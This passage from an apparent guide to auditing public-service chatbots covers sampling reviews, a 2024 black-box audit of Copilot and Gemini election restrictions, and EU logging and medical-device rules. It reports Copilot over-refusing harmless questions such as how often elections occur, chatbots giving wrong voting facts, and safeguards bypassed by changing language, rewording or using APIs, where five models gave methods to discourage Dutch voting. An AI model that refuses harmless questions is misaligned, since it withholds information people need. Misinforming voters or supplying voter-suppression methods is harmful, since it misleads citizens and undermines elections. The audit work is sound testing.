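The experts read 150 answers instead of 3,000, which at two minutes each takes 5 hours instead of 100. They couldn't save this time with a chatbot that writes its own answers, because a new model words nearly every answer differently and any of them could contain a new mistake.

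The new model does better on a net 30 questions out of 3,000. This is unlikely to be luck, since the standard error of the difference is √(60 + 30), or about 9.5 questions. But the team should still read the 30 worse answers before switching, because a better average wouldn't make up for even three answers that send people with chest pain to the wrong record.

Old questions also become less representative, so the team needs a fresh random sample after the switch. Some developers update a model without changing its name. Running a fixed list of 200 questions every night would reveal a large change by the next morning, but a small one could go unnoticed for weeks.

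### AI Forensics' test of election restrictions

Outsiders usually can't see the log or the set, but they can still run a black-box test by sending questions and studying the replies. The best example to follow is a July 2024 audit by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, with researchers from two universities.

Earlier work by the nonprofit had found factual errors in about 30 percent of Microsoft Copilot's answers to election questions. After further reports and a request for information from the European Commission, Microsoft and Google made their chatbots refuse to answer election questions. Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, in *Chatbots*, tested whether these restrictions worked:

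1. They wrote 100 questions that a citizen might ask, half about the EU elections and half about the US ones.
2. They translated them into nine other languages, and native speakers checked the translations.
3. Software put each of the 1,000 versions to Copilot twice, from internet addresses in the Netherlands.
4. It counted the refusals, which were easy to recognise because Copilot always used the same stock sentence.

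Copilot refused 502 of 1,000 times on the EU elections and 542 of 1,000 on the US ones. The averages hide large differences between languages:

| Language | Share of EU election questions Copilot refused |
|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Polish | 80% |
| Italian | 74% |
| French | 72% |
| Spanish | 58% |
| German | 28% |
| Greek, Romanian, Swedish, Dutch | 20–30% |

Each language had 50 EU questions, asked twice. Even if both runs always gave the same result, the German figure would be between about 16 and 40 percent, so chance can't explain the gap with English. Someone who tested Copilot only in English would have concluded that the restriction mostly worked.

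Google's Gemini was much more consistent and refused 98 of 100 questions. It answered the other two, which asked in German for the latest election news, with links to YouTube Music, including a Dua Lipa video. But the 98 and 50 percent figures are not fully comparable, because the Gemini test used only 20 of the questions, in five languages, and people entered them by hand. In a separate test on reworded versions of those 20 questions, in the same languages, Copilot refused 80 percent of those containing "EU" and 84 percent of those containing "US". The true gap between the products was therefore probably smaller, though the gap between languages remains.

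In that separate test, wording also affected how often Copilot refused to answer. It refused 81 percent of questions about the "European parliamentary" elections but 62 percent of those about the "Euro" elections. An auditor of a closed set should also ask each question in several ways, including clumsy ones.

Romano and colleagues also tested the APIs that developers build on. They sent ten requests for campaign strategies to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models. Google's website had refused all ten, but none of the 110 outputs from the APIs was a refusal. One request was for a plan to discourage Dutch people from voting, and five of the models provided methods. A team that builds a service on a general model therefore can't assume it gets the consumer product's safeguards. It also has to test every route to its service, such as the website, the app and any partner's site.

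The audit measured refusals, not accuracy, and a high refusal rate isn't always good. The matched questions that Copilot refused in English included how often elections take place, and refusing to answer that protects nobody. But ChatGPT, which had no such restriction, gave the researchers the false answer that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory. An auditor of a closed set needs two lists of questions, one the set can answer and one it can't, and should count mistakes on both.

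If the team publishes its set, outsiders can compare every text they receive with the published version, as well as count refusals. This lets them answer the first audit question without access to the log. Romano and colleagues wanted companies to document their restrictions and give researchers a way to test them automatically. A public service with a closed set could easily do both.

### What has changed since 2024

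The companies no longer rely on refusals as they did then. Copilot and Gemini answered questions in the much larger Innovating for the Public Good study that Gardner reported in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, a quarter of Copilot's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, and Copilot and Claude together produced three quarters of the clear errors. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots now also recommend candidates, which the 2024 restrictions should have prevented.

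Outside audits have therefore become larger and now measure whether answers are right. They still find gaps between languages, in this case English and Spanish. The 2024 percentages are out of date because the products have changed completely, but the method is still sound.

European law has changed too. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) explained why chatbots fitted it badly. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, deals mainly with content that users post, whereas a chatbot produces its own. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users, once the Commission designates them.

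On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI must therefore assess the risks of ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, undergo independent audits and give access to data. According to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply, so there are no results to judge yet. A court's or hospital's own chatbot has far too few users to fall under these rules.

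### Duties to log, monitor and admit auditors

Smaller services in the EU come under other laws, but most of the AI Act's duties on logging don't apply yet. This is the position in early December 2026:

| Duty | Who it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot | Most chatbots | Since August 2, 2026 |
| Monitor the product in use, report serious incidents | Makers of medical devices | Now |
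| Keep logs and monitor the system under the AI Act | High-risk uses on the Act's own list | From December 2, 2027 |
| The same | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |
| The same, for older high-risk systems | Systems for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 |

The last three dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. The EU postponed these rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

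Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the postponement didn't cover the duty to tell customers about a chatbot, which took effect in August.

Whether a closed-set service counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act's list includes the triage of emergency patients, so a triage chatbot may well count. If the chatbot is also a medical device, both the 2027 and 2028 dates could apply, and the team should plan for the earlier one. The list also covers systems meant to influence how people vote or to help judges apply the law, but a chatbot that only explains how to cast a ballot or which probate form to file probably isn't high-risk.

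A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use, however, must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A public hospital that launches a triage chatbot now could therefore run it for more than three years before the Act requires a log.

The EU's AI Office can already order some companies to keep data, explain their systems and provide access to them, and it can appoint outside auditors. These powers mainly cover chatbots that companies build on their own general-purpose models and chatbots inside very large platforms. A national authority normally oversees a hospital that builds a chatbot on another company's model.

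#### Medical devices

Medical-device law is stricter for now. Nehme and colleagues explain that the EU treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, or to provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. They classified their own chatbot as non-medical because it gives only general information. A service that asks about symptoms and tells the user to call an ambulance would have trouble making the same argument, even if an expert had approved every word.

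The maker of a device must collect and analyse data on its safety and performance for as long as it is in use. For the lowest-risk class, the maker writes a report and shows it to the authorities on request. For the higher classes, the maker must write regular safety reports, and an independent body audits its quality management. The law doesn't require a log like the one above, but it is hard to see how a chatbot's maker could monitor safety without one.

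These rules may change. The European Parliament's health committee has backed an amended version of a reform the European Commission proposed in December 2025, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In the UK, the medicines regulator (MHRA) published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) in September, but its recommendations aren't yet law.

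None of these European laws gives an American voter or a grieving family in Alaska a right to an audit. A public body that buys a chatbot can fill much of this gap by requiring the supplier, in the contract, to keep the log, archive every version of the set, announce model changes in advance and allow independent audits. It should settle these terms before signing, because the supplier can't later produce a log it never kept.
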